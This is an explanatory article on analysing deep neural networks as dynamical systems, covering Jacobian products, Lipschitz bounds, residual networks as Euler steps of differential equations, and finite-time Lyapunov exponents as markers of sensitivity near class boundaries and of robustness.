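# Deep neural networks as dynamical systems: breaking them into blocks to analyse robustness and uncertainty

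## What does it mean to treat a network's layers as a dynamical system?

A dynamical system has a state that changes over time according to a rule, as a pendulum or an animal population does. We can treat a deep neural network as one by using the layer number as time. An image, a sentence or a table of measurements enters the network as a list of numbers. Each layer turns the list it receives into a new one, and the last layer produces scores or probabilities. These lists, called activations, are the state, and the layers supply the rule for changing it. Mathematicians and engineers have spent well over a century working out when dynamical systems settle, when they grow without bound, and how much a small change at the start affects later states. Treating a network this way lets us ask the same questions about its activations.

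In symbols, let $x_0$ be the input and $x_k$ the vector of activations after layer $k$. A network of $N$ layers obeys

$$x_{k+1} = F_k(x_k), \qquad k = 0, 1, \dots, N-1.$$

The vector $x_k$ is the state, and $F_k$ is the layer that acts on it. In a multilayer perceptron, the simplest architecture, $F_k(x) = \sigma(W_k x + b_k)$, where $W_k$ is a matrix of weights, $b_k$ is a shift, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear activation function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In a transformer, the architecture behind language models, the state contains the activations of all tokens (pieces of text) together, because attention means each token's update can depend on the other tokens. A block is one or more consecutive layers that an analyst treats as a unit.

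Much of the interest comes from the fact that trained networks can misclassify an image they had classified correctly after a change too small for a person to notice. The textbook chapter *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems* (Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry, 2025) starts from this problem. In the dynamical picture, the altered image is a slightly different initial state, and the question is how $N$ applications of the rule change the difference.

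### Words for growth and decay

To first order, a small change $\delta$ in a layer's input changes its output by $J_k\delta$, where the Jacobian $J_k$ is the matrix of the layer's first derivatives. For example, the map $(u, v) \mapsto (u^2, 3v)$ has a diagonal Jacobian with entries 2 and 3 at the point $(1, 1)$, so raising $u$ by 0.01 raises the first output by about 0.02. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of the whole network is the product of the layers' Jacobians.

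The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches its principal directions, and the largest is its spectral norm. They differ from eigenvalues. For example, the matrix with rows $(2, -2)$ and $(0, 2)$ has 2 as its only eigenvalue, but it stretches one direction by a factor of 3.24 and the perpendicular direction by 1.24. The finite-time Lyapunov exponent is the average logarithm of such growth per layer, so a change that grows by 10% at every layer has an exponent of $\ln 1.1 \approx 0.095$.

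Training depends on the same product, because the gradient passes back through the layers' Jacobians. Ehrhardt and colleagues trained a 12-layer perceptron to separate two classes of points in the plane. The Jacobian norms fell toward zero, the weights received almost no gradient, and test accuracy stopped at 51%, about the same as guessing.

The Lipschitz constant applies to all pairs of inputs, whereas a Jacobian describes the neighbourhood of one point. It is the smallest number $L$ such that two outputs never differ by more than $L$ times the difference between their inputs. For $x \mapsto 3x + 1$, it is 3. Multiplying the constants of successive layers gives an upper bound for the network, but the bound is often loose. Suppose one layer triples the first coordinate and divides the second by three, and the next layer does the reverse. The product bound is 9, but the two layers together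 leave every vector unchanged, so the actual constant is 1.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input chosen to make the network give a wrong answer. When an input has many dimensions, tiny shifts in each can add up to a large change in the output. If a score sums 10,000 inputs with weights of plus or minus 0.01, shifting every input by 0.01 in the worst direction moves the score by 1, while shifts with random signs typically move it by about 0.01. A Lipschitz constant $L$ limits how far each score can move relative to the size of the input change. If the winning score leads the runner-up by a margin $m$, a change smaller than $m/(2L)$ moves each score by less than $m/2$, so it cannot alter the predicted class. With $m = 3$ and $L = 3$, this certified radius is 0.5.

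Loosely, stability means that small differences stay small. After 50 layers, a difference of 0.01 grows to 1.17 under $x \mapsto 1.1x$ and shrinks to about 0.00005 under $x \mapsto 0.9x$. A contraction brings any two inputs closer by at least a fixed factor. With a factor of 0.8, ten layers reduce a distance of 1 to at most 0.11. A nonexpansive map never moves two inputs farther apart, so a rotation is nonexpansive but not a contraction.

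Control theorists also study whether an equilibrium, a state that the rule leaves unchanged, is stable. An equilibrium is stable if trajectories that start near it stay near it. The usual way to prove this is to find a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, and that decreases along every trajectory. For $x \mapsto 0.9x$, the function $V(x) = x^2$ works because each step multiplies it by 0.81.

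### A residual layer as one step of a differential equation

A differential equation $dx/dt = f(x, t)$ prescribes the velocity of a state at every moment. Few such equations have solutions that anyone can write down, so numerical analysts advance them in small steps. Expanding the solution over a short time $h$ gives

$$x(t+h) = x(t) + h\,f(x(t), t) + \text{terms of order } h^2,$$

and dropping the last terms gives Euler's method: the new state is the old state plus $h$ times the velocity. A residual layer adds an update to its input instead of replacing it, so it computes $x + f(x)$. That is an Euler step with $h = 1$. The inventors of residual networks (ResNets) had no such thing in mind, as Ehrhardt and colleagues point out; they added the input back so that very deep networks would train at all. It worked on the small problem above too, where a residual network of the same 12 layers reached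 100%.

The step size is partly a convention. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues, 2025) spreads $N$ layers over a time interval of length $T$, which makes the step $T/N$, and multiplies the velocity by $N/T$ to compensate. This rescaling leaves each layer unchanged, so the step size matters less than whether one update is small enough that the velocity hardly changes during it.

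If the step size $h$ is too large, the layer behaves differently from the equation. For example, the exact solution of $dx/dt = -x$ multiplies $x$ by $e^{-h}$ after time $h$, while the Euler step multiplies it by $1-h$. At $h = 0.1$ the two factors are 0.905 and 0.9. At $h = 3$ the exact solution shrinks $x$ to about a twentieth of its starting value, but the Euler step gives $-2x$, which reverses the sign of $x$ and doubles the distance between any two points. The exact solution is a contraction for any $h > 0$, but the Euler step is nonexpansive only for $h$ between 0 and 2.

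Errors can also build up gradually when the steps are small. A frictionless oscillator has constant energy, but Euler's method multiplies that energy by $1 + h^2$ at every step, so with $h = 0.1$ it is 2.7 times too large after a hundred steps. A guarantee proved for a differential equation therefore needs a further proof that it also holds for the network.

### Where the approach came from

The idea predates deep learning's success. Weinan E's *A Proposal on Machine Learning via Dynamical Systems* (2017) credits earlier mentions to papers by Almeida, LeCun and Pineda from the late 1980s. E's paper, which has no experiments, describes deep networks as discrete dynamical systems and training as a control problem. The weights are the controls, used to steer a whole population of inputs to points from which a simple linear model can compute the answer.

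E also used this picture to explain why, in experiments, residual networks with hundreds or thousands of layers trained most easily when the skip path passed the input on unaltered. A product of that many Jacobians stays moderate only if each is close to the identity matrix. E also noted that training a network requires a good representation of the data, rather than the accurate solution of the equation needed to simulate a physical system.

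Haber and Ruthotto (2017), in *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks*, brought in a stability test. If $\lambda$ is an eigenvalue of the Jacobian of $f$, an Euler step multiplies the corresponding direction by $1 + h\lambda$, so they ask that $|1 + h\lambda| \le 1$ at every layer. They illustrated it with three networks of ten identical layers, acting on points in the plane with $h = 0.1$:

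| Eigenvalues of the weight matrix | Size of $1 + h\lambda$ | What the points do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 1.2 | Fly apart, including two that began close together |
| −2 and −2 | 0.8 | Collapse toward the origin |
| $i$ and $-i$ | 1.005 | Rotate, keeping their distances |

Collapse is stable, but it erases the differences that a classifier needs, and the training gradients vanish too. Haber and Ruthotto preferred the rotation and later designed architectures around it. Strictly, the rotating network fails their own test, because its growth factor of 1.005 per layer exceeds 1. In this it resembles the frictionless oscillator. The excess is 5% over ten layers, too small to see in a plot, but over a thousand layers it would grow to a factor of about 145 if the activation function were linear.

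A year later, *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Chen, Rubanova and colleagues, 2018) dropped the layers entirely. In a neural ODE, a network specifies the velocity $f$, and a standard numerical solver computes the output, adapting its steps to each input. Memory use during training stays constant however many steps the solver takes. The differential equation is the definition of these models, not just a way to interpret them. The survey *Understanding the Theoretical Foundations of Deep Neural Networks through Differential Equations* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) matches other kinds of skip connection to other solvers and extends this family of models to equations driven by noise.

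### Depth, training and generation

"Neural networks are dynamical systems" can mean several unrelated things, and papers that use nearly the same vocabulary may be about different ones. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) separates three clocks: depth, training and generation. In depth, activations move through the layers while the weights stay fixed. In training, the weights are the state, and each optimizer step changes them. In generation, a language model appends a token to its context and runs again on the longer text. The clocks are nested, because producing one token requires a full pass through the layers, and training determines the map that the other two iterate. Chemnitz and colleagues make part of the same distinction, between dynamics *on* the network (depth) and dynamics *of* the network (training).

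The same formulas and terms are used for different dynamical systems, which can cause confusion. Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ on a bowl-shaped loss of curvature $\lambda$ multiplies the error by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at each step, so it converges only while $\eta\lambda$ lies between 0 and 2. The arithmetic is the same as in the Euler step above, but it applies to weights instead of activations. A "Lyapunov exponent" in a paper on stochastic gradient descent measures whether training settles into a particular solution, and has no bearing on whether an altered image will fool the trained model. An "attractor" in a paper on text generation may be a phrase that the model repeats endlessly.

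State-space layers, which process sequences, can also cause confusion. Each contains a small dynamical system, but its time runs along the sequence, from one token or sample to the next. Zhao and colleagues distinguish this layer-level reading from the model-level one, in which the whole network is the system. With the weights fixed, robustness to a changed input depends on how the change passes through the layers, so from here on we treat depth as time.

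### What it can mean to decompose a network

The simplest decomposition cuts along depth. Because the network is a composition of maps, an analyst can group consecutive layers into blocks in any way, study each block, and combine the results. Some ways of combining them, such as multiplying the blocks' Jacobians, lose no information. If the analyst keeps only one number per block, such as its Lipschitz constant, information about direction is lost and the resulting bound can be too loose, as in the bound of 9 for two layers that cancel.

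One can also split a layer between its linear map and its activation function. For a given input, a ReLU activation switches some units off, so the layer's Jacobian is the weight matrix with the rows of those units set to zero. Which units are off depends on the input, and listing every pattern soon becomes impossible. *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer, 2024) treats activation functions as separate layers and describes them only by inequalities. For example, the ReLU's slope between any two points lies between 0 and 1. A bound that holds for every function satisfying this inequality also holds for the ReLU, though it is somewhat loose. The paper then analyses the network one layer at a time, which turns a large optimization problem into a chain of smaller constraints and yields a certificate for each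 layer.

A third option is to replace a block with something simpler that behaves similarly, such as a linear map, a smaller network or a differential equation. The substitute's accuracy can depend on the input. For example, the line $2x - 1$ approximates $x^2$ well near $x = 1$, giving 1.2 at $x = 1.1$, where the true value is 1.21. At $x = 2$ it gives 3, but the true value is 4. Dividing a network into blocks introduces no error by itself, but replacing a block does, and that error has to be bounded or measured.

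### Where the analogy holds and where it strains

The equation $x_{k+1} = F_k(x_k)$ is exact for every feedforward network, provided that the state contains everything the later layers use. In densely connected networks, a layer may take the outputs of all earlier layers as input, so the state has to include those outputs. Chemnitz and colleagues relate such networks to delay equations, in which the velocity depends on past states. Jacobian products and Lipschitz bounds require only the exact layer equation, not residual layers or a differential equation.

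Many theorems about dynamical systems describe what happens after infinitely many steps, which makes them difficult to apply to networks. Farid puts the depth of language models between 6 and about 100 layers and concludes that attractors and Lyapunov exponents must be replaced by finite-time versions. For example, consider a linear layer whose matrix has rows $(0.5, 10)$ and $(0, 0.5)$. Both eigenvalues are 0.5, so every change eventually dies out. But a change of size 1 in the second coordinate grows to about size 10 in a single step and doesn't drop below its original size until the eighth. A network of six such layers would therefore pass the eigenvalue test for stability but still be sensitive to small changes in its input.

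Each layer also has its own weights, whereas the textbook system applies the same rule at every step. Suppose one layer sends $(u, v)$ to $(2v, 0)$ and the next sends $(u, v)$ to $(0, 2u)$. Both maps have only zero eigenvalues, and applying either one twice gives zero. But alternating them multiplies some vectors by 4 every two layers. Haber and Ruthotto therefore require the weights to change slowly over time, in addition to their eigenvalue condition for the differential equation. Ordinary training does not enforce this slow change. Equilibria and Lyapunov functions are also harder to use, because a state that one layer leaves unchanged will generally change at the next.

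Pauli and colleagues call the dynamical interpretation very powerful but warn that it "should be taken with caution", because the inputs of different layers, which act as the system's state, usually belong to different spaces. An image classifier, for example, starts with a grid of pixels in three color channels, passes through grids of other sizes with many more channels, flattens the result into one long vector and ends with a handful of scores. The layers also apply different kinds of maps, some linear and some not. Pauli and colleagues find the interpretation more natural for networks, or stretches of networks, built from a single layer type.

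As E noted, a differential equation cannot change the dimension of its state. The common remedy, which Ehrhardt and colleagues describe, is to alternate blocks of constant dimension with plain linear layers that widen or narrow the state.

If two states are in different spaces, whether a change doubles between them depends on the units used in each. For example, multiplying all of one layer's weights and shifts by 10 in a ReLU network and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged, but the growth measured at the first of these layers rises tenfold. Growth at a single layer therefore depends partly on how the weights are scaled, whereas growth from input to output depends only on the function. Comparisons between layers are safest inside a residual network, where the skip connection carries the state forward in one fixed space.

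### Do deep residual networks approach a differential equation?

A residual network need not approach a neural ODE as it deepens, even though Euler's method converges to the true solution as its steps shrink. *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* (Sander, Ablin and Peyré, 2022) showed this for networks with $N$ layers of the form $x + \frac{1}{N} f(x, \theta_n)$. The paper bounds the distance between the network's states and the solution of an equation that interpolates between the layers. The bound contains the factor $1/N$ and the rate at which $f$ changes with depth. If neighbouring layers differ by a fixed amount, that rate grows like $N$ and cancels the factor $1/N$.

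Their two numerical counterexamples are weaker than they first appear. In one, layer $n$ adds $n/N$, and the network's output differs from the equation's by 1/2 at any depth. The output itself is about $N/2$, so the relative error vanishes as $N$ grows. In the other, the weights alternate between 1 and −1, and each layer uses only their square. Interpolating the weights gives an equation whose output is 1/3, while the network's is 1. Interpolating the updates, which are all equal, gives exactly 1, so the error comes from the choice of equation.

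Their trained networks are stronger evidence against the limit. A 300-layer network that learned the function $-x^2/2$ had jagged trajectories that crossed one another. The function reverses the order of positive inputs, which a differential equation on the line cannot do because two of its solutions would have to meet. Sander and colleagues also tried and failed to train a ResNet-101, a standard 101-layer image classifier, by recomputing its activations backward with Euler steps, which should work if the layers follow a smooth flow. They did prove that if $f$ is linear, neighbouring weights start close together, and the initial loss is small, then training keeps the weights close and the network converges to a neural ODE. Cohen, Cont and colleagues (2021) had already measured how trained weights change with depth in *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks*. Depending on details such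 as the smoothness of the activation function, they found a different differential equation, a stochastic one, or neither.

Much of the disagreement depends on how strongly each layer's update is scaled. In a network with ten thousand layers, independent random updates of typical size 1 add up to about 100. Dividing each update by the square root of the depth reduces the total to about 1, so the network still moves randomly, like a stochastic differential equation. Dividing by the depth instead reduces the random part to about 0.01, leaving only what the layers' updates have in common. *Scaling ResNets in the Large-depth Regime* (2022) establishes the stochastic limit for independent weights and an ordinary differential equation limit for weights that vary smoothly with depth. *Implicit regularization of deep residual networks towards neural ODEs* (2023) extends the ordinary limit to trained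 networks, if they begin as a discretized equation. Both limits now have counterparts for transformers. *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (2026) tracks distributions of tokens through depth, and *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (2026) studies the noisy case.

Practitioners do not use smooth or tied initial weights, and more recent work does not require them. Chizat (2025), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, starts from ordinary independent random weights and divides each update by the depth. After a fixed number of training steps, the network approaches what Chizat calls a Neural Mean ODE, in which the velocity is an average over a population of neurons. Neighbouring layers need not resemble each other, because the state moves so little per layer that its path depends on an average over many layers. With $M$ units per block, the error is of order $1/N + 1/\sqrt{NM}$.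 In a small experiment with one unit per block, the measured error followed that curve through 100 training steps. Chizat cites experiments in which transformers in this regime did as well as any at large-scale language modelling. Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026), in *Infinite ResNets are Gaussian Mean ODEs*, also let the state dimension $D$ grow and obtain a limit in which training is still plain gradient descent.

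These theorems overturn the pessimistic conclusions of 2021 and 2022, but only for networks that divide their updates by depth, start from random weights, and train for a bounded number of gradient steps. Even for these networks, convergence is slow at realistic depths. When the block width is comparable to the dimension of the state, one of the error terms of Chaintron and colleagues, $\sqrt{D/(NM)}$, is about $1/\sqrt{N}$, or 0.1 for a hundred blocks before any constants. Finding out whether a particular trained network follows a smooth flow therefore requires measuring that network, for instance by running its layers backward as Sander and colleagues did.

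## How is sensitivity to the input traced through the layers, and what has this shown?

To trace sensitivity through a network, an analyst makes a small change to the input and follows the resulting difference from layer to layer. Let $\delta_0$ be the change in the input and $\delta_k$ the difference it causes in the state after layer $k$. To first order, each layer multiplies the difference by its Jacobian, so after $N$ layers

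$$\delta_N = J_{N-1} \cdots J_1 J_0\, \delta_0 = J\,\delta_0.$$

In a multilayer perceptron, $J_k = D_k W_k$, where $W_k$ is the weight matrix and $D_k$ is a diagonal matrix that holds the slope of the activation function at each unit. The slopes depend on the input, so $J$ differs from one image to the next although the weights stay the same.

The squared length of the final difference is $\delta_0^\top J^\top J\,\delta_0$. The eigenvalues of $J^\top J$ are the squares of the singular values $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$ of $J$, and its eigenvectors are perpendicular. A tiny ball of inputs therefore turns into an ellipsoid whose axes are proportional to the singular values, and the leading eigenvector is the input direction that the network stretches most. The largest finite-time Lyapunov exponent at the input $x$ is

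$$\lambda(x) = \frac{1}{N} \ln s_1(x).$$

The largest finite-time Lyapunov exponent is positive if at least one direction of input change grows through the layers. A random change rarely points in that direction. It typically grows by a factor equal to the root mean square of all the singular values of the network's Jacobian. If an image has 784 pixels and all but one of the singular values are negligible, this factor is 28 times smaller than the factor for the worst change of the same size.

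Dividing by $N$ gives a rate per layer, which can mislead when assessing robustness. A network that stretches a change in the input 16-fold has an exponent of 0.69 if it has four layers and 0.17 if it has sixteen, but the final state moves equally far in both.

For a small network, software can compute the whole Jacobian by automatic differentiation. For a large one, the matrix would not fit in memory, but power iteration can find its leading direction without storing it. The method starts from a random direction $v$, computes $Jv$, multiplies the result by $J^\top$ in a backward pass, rescales it to length 1 and repeats. Each round multiplies the component along the $i$-th direction by $s_i^2$ before rescaling, so the leading direction eventually dominates. If $s_1$ exceeds $s_2$ by 10%, the leading component takes about 24 rounds to grow by a factor of 100 relative to the second.

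Long products cause a further numerical problem, because every vector turns toward the fastest-growing direction and the other directions get lost in rounding error. The standard remedy, described in *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks* (Clark, 2026), is to push a set of vectors forward together and make them perpendicular again at regular intervals.

Clark studies a random recurrent network, which can apply the same rule for any number of steps, so its exponents are defined as limits as the number of steps goes to infinity. A theorem of Oseledets guarantees that these limits exist and are the same for all typical trajectories, given mild conditions on the Jacobians and a distribution of states that the dynamics preserve. Clark, in collaboration with the AI models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, derived the full set of exponents for this network, which had been an open problem for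 nearly four decades. A classifier with sixteen different layers has no such limit and no such distribution. A limit would also lose the most useful information, because it would be the same for all typical inputs, whereas the finite-time exponent shows which inputs are more sensitive than others.

### When one layer undoes the stretching of another

A linear layer with matrix diag(2, 0.5) doubles the first coordinate of its input and halves the second, and a layer with matrix diag(0.5, 2) does the reverse. A network that applies one and then the other computes the identity, so the total stretching is 1 and the exponent is 0. If the network applies the first layer twice instead, the product is diag(4, 0.25), the total stretching is 4 and the exponent is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Every layer in both networks has spectral norm 2. The exponents differ because the second layer shrinks the direction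 that the first has stretched in one network and stretches it further in the other.

The alignment ratio measures this:

$$a = \frac{\ln s_1(J_{N-1}\cdots J_0)}{\sum_k \ln s_1(J_k)}.$$

The ratio is 0 for the pair that cancels and 1 for the repeated matrix. If a rotation by 45 degrees separates two copies of diag(2, 0.5), the total stretching is 2.99 and the ratio is 0.79. When the denominator is positive, the ratio cannot exceed 1, because the norm of a product is at most the product of the norms. Farid calls the ratio coherence and uses it to study language models.

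This measure also depends on how the coordinates are scaled. If the next layer compensates, rescaling a whole layer doesn't change the ratio, because the two logarithms cancel in the sum, but rescaling its coordinates separately does. In the cancelling pair, halving the first coordinate of the middle state and doubling the second turns both layers into the identity, so the apparent stretching and unstretching disappear.

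### What happens with random weights

The oldest results concern networks before training, when the weights are still random. Suppose a layer has $n$ inputs and $n$ outputs, with independent normal weights of mean 0 and variance $v/n$. The change in one output is a weighted sum of the input changes, each multiplied by a slope, and its variance is $v/n$ times the sum of their squares. Adding up the $n$ outputs shows that the layer multiplies the squared length of a random change, on average, by

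$$\chi_1 = v \times (\text{mean squared slope of the activation function}).$$

*Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole, Lahiri and colleagues, 2016) derived this multiplier for wide networks and showed that any two inputs converge toward the same state when it is below 1 (the ordered phase), while nearby inputs separate when it is above 1 (the chaotic phase). A ReLU has slope 1 for about half the units and 0 for the rest, so $\chi_1 = v/2$. Over 50 layers, a random change grows about 11-fold with $v = 2.2$ and shrinks to 7% of its size with $v = 1.8$.

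Poole and colleagues also followed pairs of inputs a finite distance apart. In their tanh networks, the length of the state settled within about four layers, while the correlation between two states took about twenty to settle. In the chaotic phase, the separation eventually levels off at a distance that depends on the weights and shifts, however close together the inputs began. They call this "transient chaos" because the network stops after a fixed number of layers.

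The multiplier also governs training, because gradients travel back through the same Jacobians. In *Deep Information Propagation*, Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) showed that gradients vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic one. In the ordered phase, the squared distance between two states falls by a factor of $e$ every $\xi = -1/\ln \chi_1$ layers. They trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). Training worked up to a depth of about $6\xi$, which is 117 layers for $\chi_1 = 0.95$. The limit disappears at $\chi_1 = 1$, which explains the advice to initialise networks at the "edge of chaos". Dropout, which switches off random units during training, removes this critical point, and switching off 1% of the units limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers.

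The theory assumed fully connected layers and bounded activation functions. *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks* (2023) concludes that, even in that setting, starting at the edge of chaos is necessary but not sufficient for the best trainability.

One reason to want more than $\chi_1 = 1$ is that the multiplier describes an average direction. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, calculated the whole distribution of singular values. For wide linear networks with normal weights and perfect average balance, the largest obeys $s_1^2 = (N+1)^{N+1}/N^N$. A single such layer already stretches its worst direction by 2. The formula also supplies a baseline for the alignment ratio:

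| Layers | Product of the layers' norms | Actual largest stretching | Exponent | Alignment ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2.6 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 5.3 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| 100 | about $10^{30}$ | 16.5 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The ratio falls steeply with depth even in an untrained network, because the directions that independent random layers stretch are largely unrelated. With 100 layers, the product of the norms overstates the actual stretching by a factor of about $10^{29}$. A low ratio in a trained network is therefore informative only when compared with the ratio in a random network of the same depth.

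Pennington and colleagues use the name dynamical isometry for the stronger condition that all singular values stay close to 1. Linear layers with orthogonal weight matrices satisfy it exactly, because they only rotate and reflect their input. Networks with tanh-like activations can come close if their weights are orthogonal and their units work mostly in the nearly linear part of the activation function. ReLU networks cannot come close, because each layer zeroes the directions that belong to its inactive units. On CIFAR-10, among networks of 200 layers with 400 units each, those that started closer to isometry learned faster.

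### Ridges between the classes

Random-matrix theory no longer applies once training has changed the weights. In *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023) mapped the exponent over the input space of a trained network. The idea comes from fluid mechanics, where ridges of large exponents mark the lines along which neighbouring particles separate.

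In Storm and colleagues' simpler task, a circle divides 40,000 points in the plane into two classes. They trained tanh perceptrons of various widths and depths on 90% of the points, with targets of plus and minus 1 and a squared-error loss, and every network reached at least 98% accuracy. They then computed the largest exponent from the input to the last hidden layer at each point of the plane. In narrow, deep networks, large positive exponents formed a ridge along the circle. The direction of greatest stretching was perpendicular to the ridge, so the networks were most sensitive to the change that moves a point into the other class. Away from the ridge, the networks pulled nearby points together.

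The ridge sharpened with depth, but the total stretching on it, $N\lambda$, levelled off. Storm and colleagues attribute this to the task. The network has to turn the small gap between neighbouring points on opposite sides of the circle into an output difference of about 1, and training doesn't reward further stretching. If the gap is 0.01, stretching by a factor of about 100 is enough. That corresponds to an exponent of 0.46 in a 10-layer network and 0.046 in a 100-layer one, so deeper networks will tend to have smaller exponents even when they are just as sensitive.

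For a harder test, they used MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, and a network of 16 hidden layers with 20 units each. The network reached 98.88% accuracy. To draw a map, they inserted a two-unit layer before the output and retrained only that layer and the output layer. The images fell into ten clusters, one per digit, with small or negative exponents in the middle of each cluster and much larger ones around the edges.

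Two checks on the high-dimensional images support the interpretation that large exponents mark class boundaries. Test images with larger exponents were misclassified more often and had higher predictive uncertainty. To measure this uncertainty, Storm and colleagues trained ten networks from different starting weights, averaged their probabilities for each image and computed the entropy of the average. The entropy is 0 when all the networks give the same digit a probability of 1, and 2.3 when the average gives every digit an equal probability. Both findings are correlations, and the paper does not compare the exponent with a measure that takes less computation, such as the gap between a network's two highest probabilities. That gap also shrinks near a boundary, so the exponent may add little to it as a warning sign.

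Storm and colleagues also altered an image of a 9 in small steps until the network classified it as a 4. The exponent was small at the start, rose as the image approached the boundary and fell again on the other side. This extends the finding to images outside the data set, though only along one path. It also shows a weakness of the exponent as a measure of safety, because the exponent was low at the original 9 even though a short path led from there to the wrong answer.

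### Wide networks lose their ridges

In the two-dimensional task, the ridges faded as Storm and colleagues added units to each layer while keeping the depth fixed. The largest singular value approached the same number at every input, yet the wide networks classified the points as well as the narrow ones.

Storm and colleagues base their explanation on a known limit in which an extremely wide network behaves like kernel regression, which compares each new input with the training examples using a fixed measure of similarity. The hidden layers then hardly need training, because they spread the inputs over so many dimensions that a single linear output layer can separate the classes. To test this, they left the weights of two hidden layers random and trained only the output weights. The error fell as the layers widened, although a fully trained network still did better.

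The output can have a sharp boundary even when the map through the hidden layers is flat, because the output weights can add up thousands of small differences between hidden units. An exponent computed only up to the last hidden layer leaves out this step.

This matters for modern networks, whose layers typically have hundreds or thousands of units, compared with 20 in the MNIST network. A map of hidden-layer exponents would reveal nothing about their classes if they behaved like the infinitely wide limit, but that limit assumes a fixed depth and a particular scaling of weights and learning rates, under which the hidden weights barely change during training. Under other scalings, the hidden layers of a very wide network can keep learning, and the argument for flat maps does not apply. Ridges are therefore well supported for narrow trained networks, but someone would have to measure the exponents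 of a large classifier to know whether it has them.

### When does a ridge mark a boundary?

*Dynamics to decision* (Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki, 2026) works out cases in which the exponent peaks at the boundary, is flat there, or has a minimum there. Its basic model has two equally common classes, each a round normal cloud of points. Let $r$ be the signed distance from the boundary, which is the line halfway between the clouds, and let $\alpha$ be the distance between their centres divided by the variance. The best possible classifier assigns the probability $1/(1+e^{-\alpha r})$ to the second class. The slope of this curve is $\alpha/4$ at the boundary and falls off on both sides, so the sensitivity of the probability has a ridge exactly on the boundary.

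The sensitivity of the score from which the network computes the probability depends on the loss function. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, leads to a score of $\alpha r$, whose slope is $\alpha$ everywhere, so there is no ridge. Squared error leads to a score of $\tanh(\alpha r/2)$, which is steepest at the decision boundary. Both classifiers have the same boundary. Storm and colleagues used squared error in their two-dimensional task, so part of what they saw may depend on that choice.

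A network's hidden layers can stretch directions that do not affect its output. Panahi and colleagues give an example with the hidden state $(\tanh x_1, \tanh 2(x_1 - 1))$ and an output that depends only on the first coordinate. The hidden stretching is 1.01 at the boundary, $x_1 = 0$, and 2.04 at $x_1 = 1$, although the stretching that reaches the output falls from 1 to 0.42 between these points. An analyst who used the ridge of hidden stretching to locate the boundary would therefore put it in the wrong place.

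The same thing happened when Panahi and colleagues trained a small network, with four hidden layers of four units each, to separate two interlocking crescents. After ordinary training, 924 of 4,813 test points (19%) had more hidden stretching than the nearest point on the boundary. The network was about 97% accurate, so most of these points were classified correctly.

With three classes, the exponent can have a local minimum on the boundary itself. Near the point where three regions meet, the two leading classes have probabilities only slightly above one third. Moving off the boundary between them quickly makes one of the two unlikely but leaves the third class plausible, and the probabilities are more sensitive to the input when only two classes are plausible. For three symmetric normal clouds, Panahi and colleagues proved that the boundary is a local minimum of the exponent wherever the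 two tied probabilities are below 0.379, and a local maximum above that value. A trained network with four hidden units showed the predicted minimum where the tied probabilities were 0.35 and the predicted maximum where they were 0.40. In both cases the direction of greatest stretching still pointed straight across the boundary, so in these models the direction is a more reliable guide to the boundary than the size of the exponent.

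### Do trained networks settle at the edge of chaos?

According to the random-weight theory, networks should be initialised at the edge of chaos. Some researchers have proposed that good networks also end up there after training. The idea comes from a hypothesis in neuroscience that the brain works near a critical point between activity that dies out and activity that grows uncontrollably. A network is subcritical if signals fade from layer to layer and supercritical if they grow.

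Vock and Meisel (2025), in *Critical dynamics governs deep learning*, measured 80 published image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Every classifier was supercritical, meaning that its largest exponent was positive, and the more accurate ones tended to have exponents closer to zero. In a regression that allowed for differences between families of architectures, the measures of criticality alone accounted for 32% to 50% of the variation in accuracy, the number of parameters and modules for 7% to 20%, and all the measures together for more than 60%. When Vock and Meisel compared old and new weights for the same architectures, they found that an improved training recipe had raised accuracy by a median of 2.8% and moved most of the models closer to criticality.

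These figures show an association, but there are reasons to doubt that the exponent's distance from zero drives it. In the table above, a 10-layer random network with perfect average balance has an exponent of 0.17, so a positive value need not mean that typical signals are growing. Deeper models also get smaller exponents simply because the calculation divides by depth, though Vock and Meisel showed that the undivided singular value predicts accuracy too. A harder problem is that the exponent depends on the scale of the output. A training method that discourages overconfident scores shrinks them and their Jacobian, which lowers the exponent even if every predicted class stays the same. Vock and Meisel also tried adding a penalty on the exponent to the training loss, and Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026), in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, did so to gain robustness,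 but whether such penalties work is a separate question.

*Adaptive self-organized criticality in deep neural networks* (Vock and Meisel, 2026) tests whether a network can reach the critical point by itself. Each unit follows a rule that uses only local information. The rule compares how much the unit's output varies across a batch of images with the average variation of the input pixels. If the output varies more, the rule weakens some of the unit's incoming weights by a small fixed amount, and if it varies less, the rule strengthens them. In each iteration, half the units applied the rule to 1% of their incoming connections.

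Vock and Meisel initialised networks with nine hidden layers of 1,600 units each, using weight scales from a quarter of a reference value to twice that value. Signals vanished within a few layers in the networks with the smallest weights and grew at every layer in those with the largest. After 20 passes through MNIST, all the networks had converged to the same state, with balanced activity and a largest exponent close to 0. The balanced activity is partly built in, because the rule pushes each unit's variation toward that of the input. The exponent is more informative because it is not available to any unit.

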